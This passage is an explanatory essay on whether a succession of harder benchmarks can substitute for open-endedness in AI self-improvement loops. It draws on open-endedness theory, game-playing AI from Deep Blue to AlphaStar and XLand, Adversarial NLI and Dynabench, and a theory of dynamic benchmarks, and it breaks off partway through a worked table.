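# Can a succession of benchmarks replace open-endedness in AI self-improvement?

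## The claim that new benchmarks can replace open-endedness

In a self-improvement loop, an AI system changes itself or its successor, tests the change, and keeps it if the score improves. The test is usually a benchmark, which is a set of tasks with a scoring rule. If each gain also makes the system better at producing the next one, the process counts as recursive self-improvement. Any such loop needs a test that can distinguish better versions from worse ones, and a fixed test no longer can once the system has mastered it.

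When a benchmark becomes too easy, a self-improvement loop can keep going in two ways. One is open-endedness, the capacity of a process to keep producing things that are new to an observer and that the observer can learn from. An open-ended system would keep inventing its own problems. The other is for people or other AI systems to write a harder benchmark each time, so that the loop never has to invent its own problems. Whether harder benchmarks can replace open-endedness depends on why people wanted open-endedness, and its advocates have given two reasons that are easy to confuse.

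### One turn of the loop

Take a coding agent, meaning a language model plus the code that gives it tools, memory and instructions. It solves 300 of the 500 programming tasks in some benchmark. A turn of the loop starts when the agent, or another model acting for it, proposes a change, for instance a routine that reruns failed tests before the agent submits an answer. A program then runs the altered agent on all 500 tasks. If the count rises to 312, the altered agent replaces the old one. If it falls to 290, the change goes in the bin. The next turn starts from the survivor. (The Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that rewrites its own code, works on a variant of this cycle.)

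Only the difference between two scores guides the cycle. An agent that solves 300 of 500 tasks has plenty of room to improve its score, but at 495 a change can gain at most five tasks, and some of those may have faulty answer keys, so even a gain means little. If the benchmark contains only short tasks, a change that would let the agent keep a month-long project in order may score 495, the same as a change that renames a variable, and the selection rule would treat them as equals. Chance also moves scores by a task or two from run to run, so a loop that continues selecting will start to keep lucky versions. A benchmark in this state is usually called saturated, meaning that it no longer separates the best systems because their scores are all close to the maximum.

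A benchmark's ceiling depends on the system as much as on the test. If the agent moves to a harder benchmark, where it solves 40 of 500 tasks, differences in score become informative again. The claim that new benchmarks can replace open-endedness rests entirely on this effect, which is hard to dispute for a single replacement. Problems arise when someone has to keep replacing the benchmark.

### What open-endedness means

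The term "open-endedness" comes from research on evolution and on artificial life, the study of simulated worlds where creatures evolve. In *Open-endedness*, Stanley, Lehman and Soros (2017) took natural evolution as their model because it is a single process that has produced new forms of life for billions of years. Evolutionary algorithms, which imitate it by breeding candidate solutions to a problem, run for perhaps a couple of days and then converge or get stuck. Stanley and colleagues wrote that even algorithms that look for variety stop producing anything interesting within days, because there are only so many ways for a robot to walk or places to go in a maze. These programs lack a supply of new problems. In nature, trees were one solution to the problem of survival, and they made giraffes possible. Stanley and colleagues concluded that the most powerful open-ended system would generate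 new challenges along with new solutions.

They doubted that anyone had a foolproof way to measure this. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, offered a formal definition. A system S produces a sequence of artifacts, X₁, X₂, X₃ and so on, which can be aircraft designs, research papers or successive versions of an agent. An observer O watches them arrive. After seeing the first t artifacts, the observer has a statistical model, written X̂ₜ, that predicts later ones. The loss ℓ(t, T) is the size of the error when an observer who has seen t artifacts predicts artifact number T. The letter E marks an average over whatever is random in the system. The system is open-ended for that observer if two conditions hold:

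- Novelty: for every t and every T > t, there is a T′ > T such that E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)].
- Learnability: for every T, and for every t and t′ with t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)].

Novelty requires that, for an observer whose knowledge is fixed at time t, every artifact is followed by a later one that is harder to predict. Learnability requires that studying more of the history always reduces the observer's error in predicting a given future artifact.

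A series of puzzle books illustrates both. Book 1 uses one trick, book 2 uses that trick and a second, and book T uses T tricks. The observer is a reader who has read the first t books and tries to predict what book T will contain. The error is the number of tricks in book T that the reader has not yet met, which is T − t.

| Books read (t) | Error on book 5 | Error on book 10 | Error on book 20 |
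|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 9 | 19 |
| 3 | 2 | 7 | 17 |
| 4 | 1 | 6 | 16 |

The errors rise along each row (novelty) and fall down each column (learnability). If the publisher runs out of tricks after book 10 and only reshuffles the old ones, a reader who stopped at book 3 has an error of 7 on book 10 and on every book after it. The error stops rising, so novelty fails. A benchmark that never changes eventually stops providing novelty in the same way.

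Randomness does not make a system open-ended. Hughes and colleagues use the example of a television that shows uniform noise. Once the viewer has learned the statistics of the noise, later pictures are no harder to predict than earlier ones. If somebody keeps switching to arbitrary channels, the pictures become surprising again, but they are not learnable, because knowing the old channels does not help the viewer predict the next one.

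Two features of the definition matter for the dispute about benchmarks. Open-endedness is relative to an observer, so a series of aircraft designs can be open-ended for an engineering student, incomprehensible to a mouse and familiar to an alien with better aircraft. It can also last for a limited time. Hughes and colleagues give the example of AdA, an agent that learned in a simulated three-dimensional world with 25 billion possible task variants, where a program picked the tasks from which the agent could learn most. Novelty began to level off after about a month of training, so they class AdA as finitely open-ended over that horizon. If even a system with an automatic supply of tasks needs a richer world after a month, a person who adds new tasks when they are needed is doing something the system has so far not done for itself.

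### Two reasons to want it

The simpler argument for open-endedness is that fixed objectives run out. Hughes and colleagues argue that POET, a system that evolves obstacle courses together with the agents that cross them, will stall once its agents can handle every terrain its settings can describe. They also argue that a language model trained once on a fixed body of text will eventually stop surprising an observer who can model that text. New benchmarks answer this argument directly, because they replace the objectives that ran out. Hughes and colleagues come close to granting this when they note that developers periodically retrain models on new data, some of it from the models' interactions with people, so one could say the data are not really fixed.

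The other reason comes from *Abandoning Objectives*, in which Lehman and Stanley (2011) argued that pursuing an ambitious objective can prevent a search from reaching it, because the steps that lead there often do not look like progress. They call this deception. Their example is the woven finger trap, where the obvious way to get free is to pull your fingers apart, but this tightens the trap and you have to push them further in first. A self-improvement loop that keeps only changes that raise the score would discard steps like that push.

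In *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*, Stanley and Lehman (2015) describe an experiment that compared two ways of searching for a small neural network to steer a simulated robot through a maze. The network used distance sensors and a rough compass towards the goal, and the robot had a fixed time to get there. One search rewarded robots for finishing close to the goal, but some dead ends ran close to the goal, so a robot could score well while stuck in one. The other, novelty search, ignored the goal and rewarded robots for behaving differently from earlier ones. It scored a behaviour x as ρ(x) = (1/k) Σ dist(x, μᵢ), the average distance from x to its k nearest neighbours μᵢ among the recorded behaviours, so a robot that ended up in a well-visited corner scored low. They reported that novelty search found a solution in 39 of 40 runs and the goal-directed search in 3 of 40.

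The book also applies the argument to technology. The first computers used vacuum tubes, but the people who developed them were not trying to build a computer, and the idea of computation would not have led anyone to invent the tubes.

A curriculum is a sequence of tasks ordered so that each prepares a system for the next. Researchers had long used curricula to steer a search around dead ends, but Lehman and Stanley objected in their 2011 paper that this works only when the designer already knows the steps, and that for ambitious goals the steps may be impossible to work out in advance. A succession of benchmarks is a curriculum that its designers write as they go along, so the same objection applies. Each new benchmark solves the problem of exhaustion, but it solves deception only if the designers happen to have picked, by insight or luck, a skill that the distant result turns out to need.

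The maze results are some evidence, but weaker evidence than the book suggests. The robots started with no knowledge, whereas a loop built on a language model starts with a great deal of what people have written, including what they have found worth trying. Stanley and Lehman report that novelty search also failed as mazes grew more complicated, though later than the goal-directed search did. Combining the two methods may not solve the problem, because *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining* (2012) points out that putting a deceptive objective back into the search brings back the deception. The same paper acknowledges that objectives are sometimes useful.

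Stanley and Lehman concede that objectives work well when the goal is only one step away, which considerably helps the case for benchmarks. Benchmark authors usually aim just past what current systems can do, so each benchmark may be a modest, harmless objective. The remaining objection is that a long run of sensible small steps can still lead in the wrong direction, to a dead end. Woolley (2012), in a dissertation that Stanley supervised, observed that researchers praise algorithms that reliably hit established benchmarks. This makes a dead end more likely because it strengthens the pursuit of objectives in general.

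### The supplier as part of the system

The best case for benchmarks counts the people who write them as part of the system. The loop on its own is closed-ended because it improves until it reaches its target and then stops. But people watch what the loop produces and write the next benchmark in response. On this view, the system S includes both the loop and the benchmark writers, and each benchmark, paired with the agent that masters it, is one artifact. If later artifacts keep getting harder to predict from any earlier point, and if studying the earlier ones helps an observer predict the later ones, then S meets the definition of open-endedness even though the loop alone does not.

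Much of this reply draws on Hughes and colleagues. Their informal example of an open-ended system is a research laboratory whose papers keep surprising a student elsewhere and make more sense to a student who has read the earlier ones. In discussing safety, they describe a joint process in which people and AI systems build on their own knowledge and come to understand each other's. Stanley and colleagues give a small working example, the website Picbreeder, where visitors bred images from other visitors' images and the archive kept branching into new kinds of picture. They thought it showed some open-ended properties, with people choosing which images to breed.

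Picbreeder is also relevant to deception. Its visitors wanted different things, so the site had no single objective and kept pictures that led nowhere obvious. People who create benchmarks are also scattered and disagree about what matters, so together they could well find steps that no planner would have chosen. This is less likely if every developer optimizes for the same few famous benchmarks, because the self-improvement loop is then never exposed to that variety.

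The definition of open-endedness requires an observer outside the system. A benchmark author whose work feeds the loop is inside it, so someone else has to be the observer. If people supply all the novelty, the combined system is open-ended but advances only as fast as people work, which may be much slower than advocates of recursive self-improvement have in mind.

The AI researcher Shunyu Yao comes close to this position with a different argument in *The Second Half* (2025). In what he calls the first half of AI, researchers invented methods to do better on benchmarks, then made harder benchmarks and repeated the process. The methods got more recognition than the benchmarks. By his count, the paper that introduced the Transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, had over 160,000 citations, while the workshop report on its main benchmark had about 1,300. Tasks were easier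 to create than methods because people could copy them from things humans already did. Then a general recipe (pre-training on language, scale, and reasoning) began to solve new tasks with few new ideas. Yao argues that deciding what AI should do and how to measure it now matters more than training.

Yao does put the supply of targets at the centre, but he does not say that a succession of harder tests will be enough. He thinks that approach is breaking down, because harder benchmarks get solved "increasingly soon". He blames inertia for the usual response, which is to replace a saturated exam with a harder one. Yao would rather question the format. Most benchmarks have the agent work alone, although a real customer-service conversation goes back and forth. Most also score tasks independently and average the results, although an engineer gets better at a codebase by working in it. His concern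 is usefulness, because as he saw it in 2025, AI had won olympiad medals but hardly changed the economy. The essay does not discuss open-endedness or self-improvement loops. Still, his point about inertia makes the deception argument concrete, because it describes benchmark designers who keep refining the kind of test they already have.

### Pace, cost, transfer and reach

A succession of benchmarks could satisfy the definition and still fail in practice. Novelty requires only that a harder artifact comes eventually, which could mean in ten years. So the first thing to check in any field is whether a new benchmark arrived before the old one saturated. If it didn't, the loop was selecting on noise in the meantime. If Yao is right that each benchmark lasts less time than the last, suppliers have to produce new ones faster to avoid such gaps.

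Making new benchmarks also takes money, expert labour and computing. Copying tasks from human life required few of these resources while systems were weak. A test that challenges a strong system may need specialists to write it and more specialists to check the answers. Over a long succession, the important question is whether each new benchmark takes more resources to make as systems become more capable.

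Open-endedness does not guarantee transfer, which means improvement on tasks other than the ones the system trained on or that guided selection. Hughes and colleagues count the Go program AlphaGo as open-ended for human observers but also say that its ability is narrow. Yao recalls that OpenAI once hoped to turn the digital world into a collection of game-like training environments, but that agents trained in one environment were no use in another. His own agent for text-based games, built on an early language model in 2019, needed millions of steps to improve at a single game and could not carry the skill to a new one. He credits stronger language pre-training, combined with reasoning, for better transfer since then. Without transfer, a succession of benchmarks produces only separate skills. Where transfer is strong, even a badly chosen benchmark can teach something that the next one needs,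 and the deception argument is much weaker.

The last test is whether benchmarks can set targets beyond what people can grade. Setting a target can take less ability than hitting it, because some answers are much easier to check than to find. For example, a person can write software tests for a program they could not have written. In *Life lessons from reinforcement learning*, Jason Wei proposes the "verifier's rule", which states that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. He generalises from the history of deep learning, and nobody has measured the proportion. He adds that people can sometimes make checking easier by preparing for it. A list of famous Dutch footballers helps in grading answers to "name a Dutch soccer player", although an obscure name still has to be looked up. Where checking is as hard as solving, people can supply benchmarks only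 up to roughly the level of their own judgement. Hughes and colleagues reach a similar limit from their definition of open-endedness. Once people can no longer understand what a system produces, its output stops being learnable for them, so the system is no longer open-ended for human observers, even if another machine might rate its output as inventive.

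## Games as targets, from chess to StarCraft

Games are the longest-running succession of targets people have chosen for AI. Researchers worked on chess for decades before IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Atari video games and Go followed, and then Dota 2 and StarCraft II, two online games with professional players. Games make convenient targets because the rules determine who won. Nobody has to grade the play, so a program can become far better than any person and still get a reliable score.

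The later games were harder, and simple counts show part of the difference. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) compares Dota 2 with the two board games, and *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues) gives similar figures for StarCraft II.

| Game | Choices at each step | Steps in a game | Hidden information |
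|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | about 35 | about 80 | no |
| Go | about 250 | about 150 | no |
| Dota 2 | 8,000 to 80,000 | about 20,000 | yes |
| StarCraft II | about 10²⁶ | thousands | yes |

The number of choices in the video games depends on how the researchers encoded the controls, so the figures in the last two rows are rougher than those in the first two.

### From chess knowledge to self-play

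Chess was difficult because it has so many possible positions, about 10⁴⁷ according to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026). Deep Blue searched through moves, replies and replies to the replies, then scored the resulting positions with an evaluation function, a formula for how good a position is. Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001), in *Deep Blue*, credited their machine's success to factors including a purpose-built chess chip, massive parallel computing and a complex evaluation function. Schaeffer (2001), in *A Gamut of Games*, put its speed at 200 million positions a second and Kasparov's at two. Deep Blue lost its first match against Kasparov 4–2 in 1996 and won the rematch 3½–2½. Its knowledge of chess came from people, and its engineers tried to include every evaluation term they could find in chess books.

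Researchers took that help away with the Atari games, which learning programs began to master around 2013. The programs received the pixels on the screen and the score, and had to work out the rest by reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error with a reward.

In Go the obstacle was evaluation. *Learning to Play* notes that no scientist had found successful rules of thumb for judging a Go position, so programs had to learn to judge one. DeepMind's AlphaGo learned from databases of human games, combined what it had learned with search, and beat the world champion in 2016. Its successor AlphaGo Zero used no human games. It learned by self-play, in which a system's opponent is a copy or an earlier version of itself. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, then turned the method into AlphaZero,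 which could also learn chess and shogi (Japanese chess, with about 10⁷¹ positions). AlphaZero's training repeats four steps:

1. A neural network with random initial settings θ looks at a position. It outputs a list of probabilities **p**, one for each legal move, and a number v that predicts the result (−1 for a loss, 0 for a draw, +1 for a win).
2. Before each move, the program explores many continuations, using **p** and v to decide which deserve attention. The share of visits each move received gives a new list of probabilities, **π**. The program picks moves for both sides this way.
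3. When the game ends, the rules give the true result, z.
4. The program adjusts θ to reduce the loss l = (z − v)² − **π**ᵀ log **p** + c‖θ‖², and the updated network plays the next games.

The first term of the loss penalises a wrong prediction of the result, the second penalises move probabilities that differ from what the search found, and the third keeps the network's settings small. Suppose the network gives three legal moves probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and predicts a result of 0.1, where a win counts as 1. The search looks further ahead and changes the probabilities to 20%, 70% and 10%, and the player goes on to win. The first term is then (1 − 0.1)² = 0.81 and the second is 1.14. If the network adopted the search's probabilities, the second term would fall to 0.80, its lowest possible value. The network therefore learns to predict immediately what previously required a search,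 and the next search starts from a better prediction.

AlphaGo Zero had an explicit self-improvement loop. After each round of training, the new player played the best one so far and replaced it only if it won more than 55% of their games. AlphaZero dropped this test and continually updated a single network.

AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a champion chess program designed much like Deep Blue, after four hours of training. It used 5,000 specialised chips to generate its training games. In a 100-game match, AlphaZero won 28 games and drew 72, while searching 80,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million. It also won 90 of 100 shogi games against the champion program Elmo, losing eight, and 60 of 100 Go games against a version of AlphaGo Zero that had trained for three days.

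Self-play solves part of the supply problem, because the opponent improves at the same rate as the player. But the game's rules are fixed, and they set a ceiling. Experts believe that perfect chess ends in a draw, and Silver and colleagues observed that the many draws in high-level chess compress ratings. A game can saturate much as a benchmark does, and then somebody has to choose another game.

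### Hidden information, long games and the league

In Dota 2, two teams of five fight over a map and see only what is near their own units and buildings. Games last about 45 minutes, so the benefit of a decision may appear thousands of steps later. OpenAI Five used a network that chose actions directly, without searching ahead. It trained against its latest version in 80% of games and against older versions in the rest. Berner and colleagues attributed its performance mainly to scale, as the model was 20 times larger than AlphaGo's and trained 25 times as long.

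In April 2019 OpenAI Five beat the Dota 2 world champions, Team OG, 2–0. OpenAI then opened it to the public for four days, and it won 99.4% of 7,257 games. That total includes 3,140 games that the humans abandoned, but it still won about 99% of the rest. Twenty-nine teams beat it. The game was slightly easier than the one people play, because the system supported only 17 of the 117 heroes, and hand-written code decided which items to buy.

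A weakness of self-play became more serious in StarCraft II. Some strategies in the game beat each other in a circle, like rock, paper and scissors. A system that trains only against its latest self can learn paper to beat rock, then scissors, then rock again, winning each time but ending up where it started. An older remedy, fictitious self-play, trains the system against an even mixture of all its past versions.

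DeepMind's AlphaStar used a league in which opponents did not all get equal time. Vinyals and colleagues set it up with three kinds of player:

- Main agents, which became the final product, played mostly against the opponents that gave them trouble. If three opponents beat a main agent in 60%, 30% and 10% of games, it would meet them in roughly those proportions. Some of its games were ordinary self-play.
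- Main exploiters played only the current main agents, to find their weak points.
- League exploiters looked for weaknesses shared by the whole league.

The researchers periodically reset the exploiters so that they would try something new. Twelve agents trained for 44 days and produced almost 900 distinct players. In smaller experiments, the main agents' rating was 1,540 without exploiters and 1,824 with both kinds. Plain self-play reached 1,519, but it won an average of 46% of games against the past version that beat it most often, compared with 71% for the mixed training.

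In anonymous online games, AlphaStar reached Grandmaster level, StarCraft's top league, with each of the game's three races and ranked above 99.8% of rated human players. Unlike OpenAI's public trial, the test did not measure how well the system would perform against people who could play it repeatedly and look for weaknesses.

Unlike AlphaZero, AlphaStar also needed human data. It began by imitating recordings of human games, which alone put it above 84% of players, and later training penalised it for straying far from human play. In the smaller experiments, an agent trained without human data had a rating of 149, well below the 418 of the game's "Very Easy" built-in opponent. Vinyals and colleagues explain why using the example of an agent that fights well with ground units. If it starts building aircraft and uses them badly, it loses more games, so trial and error steers it away from a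 strategy that would eventually have paid off. This is deception in Lehman and Stanley's sense, and the researchers overcame it by using steps that human players had already found.

### Did the games form a curriculum?

The agents did not progress from one game to the next. DeepMind trained a separate AlphaZero for each of its three games, and DeepMind's *Generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play* (2021) acknowledges that the agents for Atari, StarCraft II and Dota 2 were also trained separately for each game. None could learn a new game without restarting its training. The nearest exception was in Dota 2, whose publisher kept changing the rules. Over ten months, OpenAI transferred its trained network more than twenty times to altered versions of the game or of OpenAI's own code, a process it called surgery. Without surgery, the team could not have switched to a new release eight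 days before the match with OG. Training could therefore continue on the same network after the target changed, if the change was small enough.

Researchers, however, carried much from game to game. Search carried over from Deep Blue to AlphaZero in a different form, but OpenAI Five and AlphaStar played without it. AlphaZero, OpenAI Five and AlphaStar all used learned estimates of who is winning, self-play, and engineering for training on thousands of chips. AlphaStar needed a modified form of self-play because StarCraft strategies can beat one another in a cycle. If people and programs together count as one system, that system did learn from the series. But the series provides little evidence about whether a self-improving agent could have progressed through it, because the gains accumulated in the researchers' knowledge and code.

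Even to researchers, the series may look like a curriculum only in hindsight. Berner and colleagues call games "stepping stones" and list them by date, but methods did not pass from one game to the next in that order. Computers won at chess first, using hand-made knowledge that Silver and colleagues say could not be moved to other problems without significant human effort. The breakthrough in Go came from learning, which researchers then applied to chess. So the two decades of better chess programs after Deep Blue were not obviously a step towards Go, although each program scored higher than the last. Such lists also leave out games from which researchers learned nothing. Within Dota 2, where one team controlled the sequence, Berner and colleagues say they started with something simple and added features gradually, as engineers usually do, rather than "to build a perfect curriculum".

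The objection can go too far. Programmers had been holding StarCraft competitions for about a decade before AlphaStar, so nobody picked the game in hindsight. AlphaStar's designers also valued it because it combined hidden information, long games and cyclic strategies. AlphaStar's league shows that people can choose a target that forces them to invent a new method. I would not conclude from this that they can plan the whole order of targets in advance.

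Researchers found games to use as targets with almost no effort, though they needed a lot of computing to master them. Go and shogi already existed when Deep Blue won, and the publisher of Dota 2 had spent over a decade developing its rules for other reasons. This makes games a favourable case for human-supplied targets, and perhaps an unrepresentative one.

### XLand and generated games

In *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues at DeepMind (2021) replaced the hand-picked game with XLand, a set of games generated by a program. Each task consists of a simulated three-dimensional world, a goal for each player, and the other players' strategies. A goal combines simple relations, for example "hold a purple sphere while near a yellow sphere, or see the opponent". With around 200 such relations, XLand contains more than 10³⁷ different two-player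 games.

Most of these tasks are too easy or too hard for a given agent to learn from, so XLand filters them. The agent and a player that acts at random each try a proposed task ten times. The score is the number of time steps, out of 900, in which the goal holds. With the paper's example settings, the agent trains on the task only if three conditions are met: it beats the random player by more than 2 points every time, it never scores above 450, and the random player averages below 5. The settings also change during training. Several agents learn side by side, and when one is clearly better, its network and filter settings replace a weaker agent's, with small random changes to the settings.

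DeepMind ran five generations of this training. Each new generation began by imitating the best agent of the previous one, and that agent also joined the pool of opponents. In the first two generations, the agent earned one reward for reaching its goal and another for then undoing it, which taught it to explore.

Each agent in the final generation trained on about 3.4 million tasks. The best agent scored on 95% of the held-out test tasks, and Stooke and colleagues found that the rest were impossible even for a human. This is a low bar, because an agent scores if it satisfies the goal for a single time step. The best agent's results on tasks that people wrote by hand are more informative. These include hide and seek and capture the flag, which the agent had never played. On a selection of them, it reached 39% of a generous upper limit without practice and 77% after 30 minutes of further training.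 An agent trained from scratch for the same 30 minutes reached 9% and got no reward on most of the tasks. Earlier game-playing agents lacked this ability to transfer what they had learned to new games.

Performance fell by about 65% when the researchers turned off the filter that fitted tasks to the agent. However, they compared the filter only with random sampling from the same space, so we can't tell from the experiment whether it is better than a good sequence of games written by people. People had also fixed the ingredients of the training worlds. These worlds never contained a pit with no way out, and when the researchers built one, the agents walked into it and stayed there. AdA, the agent whose novelty eventually levelled off, also trained in XLand. It adapted to unfamiliar hand-written tasks as efficiently as humans do, according to *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task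 Space*.

### Language models at the chessboard

General-purpose language models have made chess a useful target again. In August 2025 Google DeepMind and Kaggle, a platform for data-science competitions, held an exhibition tournament on a new site called Game Arena. OpenAI's o3 won. Chessdom's *AI models chess rating list published* reports that the organisers also ran more than 40 matches between each pair of models, with moves given as text and without tools or legality checks.

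Such a tournament ranks the models only against each other, so the winner may still be weak. *ChessArena* (2026) tested 13 language models in more than 800 games, and none beat Maia-1100, a program that plays at human amateur level. Some lost to a player that chose its moves at random. Newer models may well do better. The study also trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on chess, and it played nearly as well as much larger reasoning models. Chess had saturated as a test for specialised programs, but it could still distinguish between general-purpose models that weren't built to play it.

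In February 2026 Game Arena added poker and Werewolf, a game in which players talk to find the hidden enemies among them. Kelly (2026), in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*, gave the familiar reason that chess players can see the whole position, while people making real decisions rarely have complete information. The Decoder's *Gemini models dominate new AI rankings for strategic board games* reported that Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash led all the rankings at the time. *MindGames* (2026), which grew out of a research competition, also uses several games, because its organisers think that a single game cannot capture how models reason about other players over a long interaction. ARC-AGI-3 goes further and gives models interactive games whose rules they have to discover. Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* describes a plan to keep adding games to Game Arena,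 including Go and video games. Models there face stronger opponents whenever a developer enters a better model, but people still choose the next game.

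## Adversarial NLI and Dynabench: test questions written to defeat the current model

A Go program that plays itself always has an opponent of its own strength, and the rules determine who won. Language has no rules that settle whether one sentence follows from another, so a person has to judge whether a model's answer is right. In 2019 researchers at Facebook AI and the University of North Carolina tried to give language models an opponent too. They paid people to write questions that the current model would get wrong, trained a new model on the results, and then paid people to do the same to the new model.

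These experiments used BERT and RoBERTa, outdated models from 2018 and 2019 that sorted sentences into categories rather than holding a conversation. But the experiments recorded how much harder the writers had to work as the models improved, and they led other researchers to develop a mathematical theory of when the process stalls.

### How a round works

The task was natural language inference, or NLI. A model reads a passage and a second sentence, called the hypothesis, and decides whether the hypothesis is definitely correct, definitely incorrect or neither. Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial NLI*, collected questions in rounds:

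1. A paid worker receives a passage and one of the three answers, and writes a hypothesis for which that answer is right.
2. The current model answers immediately, and the worker sees how probable it thought each answer was. If the model is right, the worker tries again, up to five times in the first round and ten times in later ones.
3. If the model is wrong, the worker explains why, and two other people check the answer. A third person breaks ties, and the researchers discard a question if the checkers still disagree with the writer.
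4. The researchers set aside some of the confirmed questions as a test. They train a new model on the rest, together with the questions that the old model got right, and the next round starts against the new model.

One passage described a goose that ran onto a rugby field and left while the crowd chanted its name. A worker wrote that the crowd believed they knew the goose's name. That follows from the story, but the model answered "neither".

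Workers in round 1 wrote questions to defeat BERT. In rounds 2 and 3 they faced several RoBERTa models, and the software picked one at random each turn so that workers couldn't exploit the quirks of a single model. Round 3 also added passages from news, fiction, debate transcripts and instructions to those from Wikipedia.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training examples | 16,946 | 45,460 | 100,459 |
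| Model disagreed with the writer | 29.7% | 16.6% | 17.5% |
| Checkers confirmed the model's error | 18.3% | 8.1% | 8.6% |
| Average tries per passage | 3.4 | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| Average seconds per confirmed error | 199 | 355 | 284 |

Questions that the model got wrong became harder to write. The confirmed error rate rose slightly in round 3 because of the new kinds of passage, but on Wikipedia passages alone it fell to 6.9%. The content of the questions also changed. Of those a linguist examined, more than a third relied on numbers or dates in round 1, but fewer than a fifth did in round 3, where wordplay, negation and comparisons were more common.

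Each round also produced a harder test. RoBERTa scored 19% on round 2's test before training on that round's questions and 44% afterwards. Workers then wrote round 3 against the improved version, which scored 20% on the new test. The 19% and 20% scores are below the 33% expected from guessing because the tests contained only questions that a similar model had just missed. After training on all three rounds, RoBERTa scored 74%, 49% and 44% on their respective tests, but above 90% on two older inference benchmarks, SNLI and MNLI.

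Nie and colleagues also trained a version of RoBERTa on the hypotheses alone, without the passages. It scored 46% on the round 2 test and 43% on the round 3 test, nearly as well as the model trained on both. They concluded that the tests were very hard, but the result also suggests that much of the improvement from retraining came from learning how the workers phrased things.

Nie and colleagues expected the procedure to outlast any fixed test. If the benchmark saturated quickly, they wrote, "we will always be able to collect a new round". They were claiming that people can keep writing harder questions.

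### Dynabench

In 2020, Facebook AI turned the procedure into a public website, Dynabench, where anyone could try to fool a model and other people checked the results. In a 2021 blog post, *Dynaboard*, the company promised evolving benchmarks that "won't saturate". *Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) describes the site and its first four tasks.

| Task | Rounds | Examples | Confirmed model errors |
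|---|---|---|---|
| Natural language inference | 4 | 170,294 | 33.2% |
| Answering questions about a passage | 2 | 36,406 | 33.7% |
| Judging whether a text is positive or negative | 3 | 19,975 | 35.0% |
| Detecting hate speech | 4 | 41,255 | 43.9% |

Kiela and colleagues took the high error rates as proof that language understanding was far from solved, though they cautioned against comparing the rates across tasks. The rate for inference is puzzling because nearly all of those examples come from Adversarial NLI, for which Nie and colleagues had reported a confirmed error rate of 9.5%. The two papers probably counted differently.

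The hate-speech project used trained analysts instead of casual workers. For about half of the entries after round 1, they also made a minimal edit that reversed the correct answer, which showed where the model separated hateful from non-hateful text. After four rounds, the retrained model scored 94% on HateCheck, a separate set of diagnostic tests, and beat the models tested in the HateCheck paper. This is some evidence that training a model on questions written to defeat it can also improve its performance on other questions.

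Kiela and colleagues anticipated that writers might concentrate on a model's latest weakness while newer models got worse at questions from earlier rounds, so they recommended testing on every round so far. They also acknowledged that questions written to fool a model may be unnatural. An earlier study had found that training only on such questions made a model worse at ordinary ones, although mixing the two kinds avoided this. They had no complete solution for tasks where the model writes free text, because it is harder to establish that a free-text answer is wrong.

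The researchers also conceded that the method is expensive. An Adversarial NLI example cost about $1.00 to write and check, compared with $0.50 for SNLI and $0.64 for MNLI. They expected the cost to rise each round as models became harder to fool, but hoped that each example would be worth more and that the benchmark would last longer.

Facebook's researchers kept extending the platform. *Dynaboard* (Ma, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) let developers upload models for scoring in the cloud, so old and new models could be tested on the same rounds. *Dynatask* (2022) let other researchers set up their own tasks. Facebook then handed Dynabench to MLCommons, an industry and academic consortium that runs benchmarks for AI hardware. By then the site had over 1,800 registered users and more than 500,000 examples. MLCommons planned to use it to host competitions on the quality of datasets, a different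 purpose from fooling the latest model.

### Why progress can stall after three rounds

Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2022), in *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks*, asked whether models must keep improving as the rounds go on. Their assumptions are mostly generous:

- There is a fixed population of questions, D, and each question has one of two answers. Some model of the kind the builders use could answer them all correctly.
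- The builders are good but imperfect. Given any mix of questions, they produce a model that gets at most a fraction ε of that mix wrong.
- The writers are perfect. Given a model, they find exactly the questions in D that it gets wrong.

The loop starts with an ordinary collection of questions, D₀. In round t, the builders fit a model hₜ to the current mix Dₜ, and the writers return the set Eₜ of questions it gets wrong. The next mix, Dₜ₊₁, gives equal weight to D₀ and to each error set found so far. At the end, all the models answer each question by majority vote. The aim is to get the vote's error on D well below ε, because the last few percent may include the questions that matter most.

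If the builders were perfect (ε = 0), three models would be enough. No model would repeat an earlier model's mistake, so at most one of the three would be wrong on any question and the vote would always be right.

Imperfect builders can repeat some mistakes. Suppose D₀ matches D. The first model, h₀, is wrong on at most ε of the questions. Half of the next mix consists of h₀'s errors, so h₁ can be wrong on up to 2ε of those and still meet its limit of ε overall. The third mix has three equal parts, so h₂ can be wrong on up to 3ε of any part. The vote fails only where at least two models are wrong:

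- h₀ and h₁ are both wrong on at most ε × 2ε = 2ε² of D.
- h₀ and h₂ are both wrong on at most ε × 3ε = 3ε².
- h₁ and h₂ are both wrong on at most 2ε × 3ε = 6ε².

The total is 11ε². If ε is 1%, three rounds bring the error down to at most 0.11%. If D₀ differs from D, the bound grows by 8εd, where d measures how much the difference can matter. (It is the largest gap between D₀ and D in how often any two models disagree.)

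Further rounds hardly improve the guarantee. Shirali and colleagues proved that for three or more rounds, and any weighting of the mix or the votes, there is a population and a permissible sequence of models for which the vote is still wrong on at least ε²/8 of the questions.

To work through their construction by hand, let ε be 10% and let D contain 800 equally likely questions. Every model gets 20 of them wrong, including question 1.

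| Model | Questions it gets wrong | Error on all 800 | Error on its training mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 to 20 | 2.5% | 2.5% |
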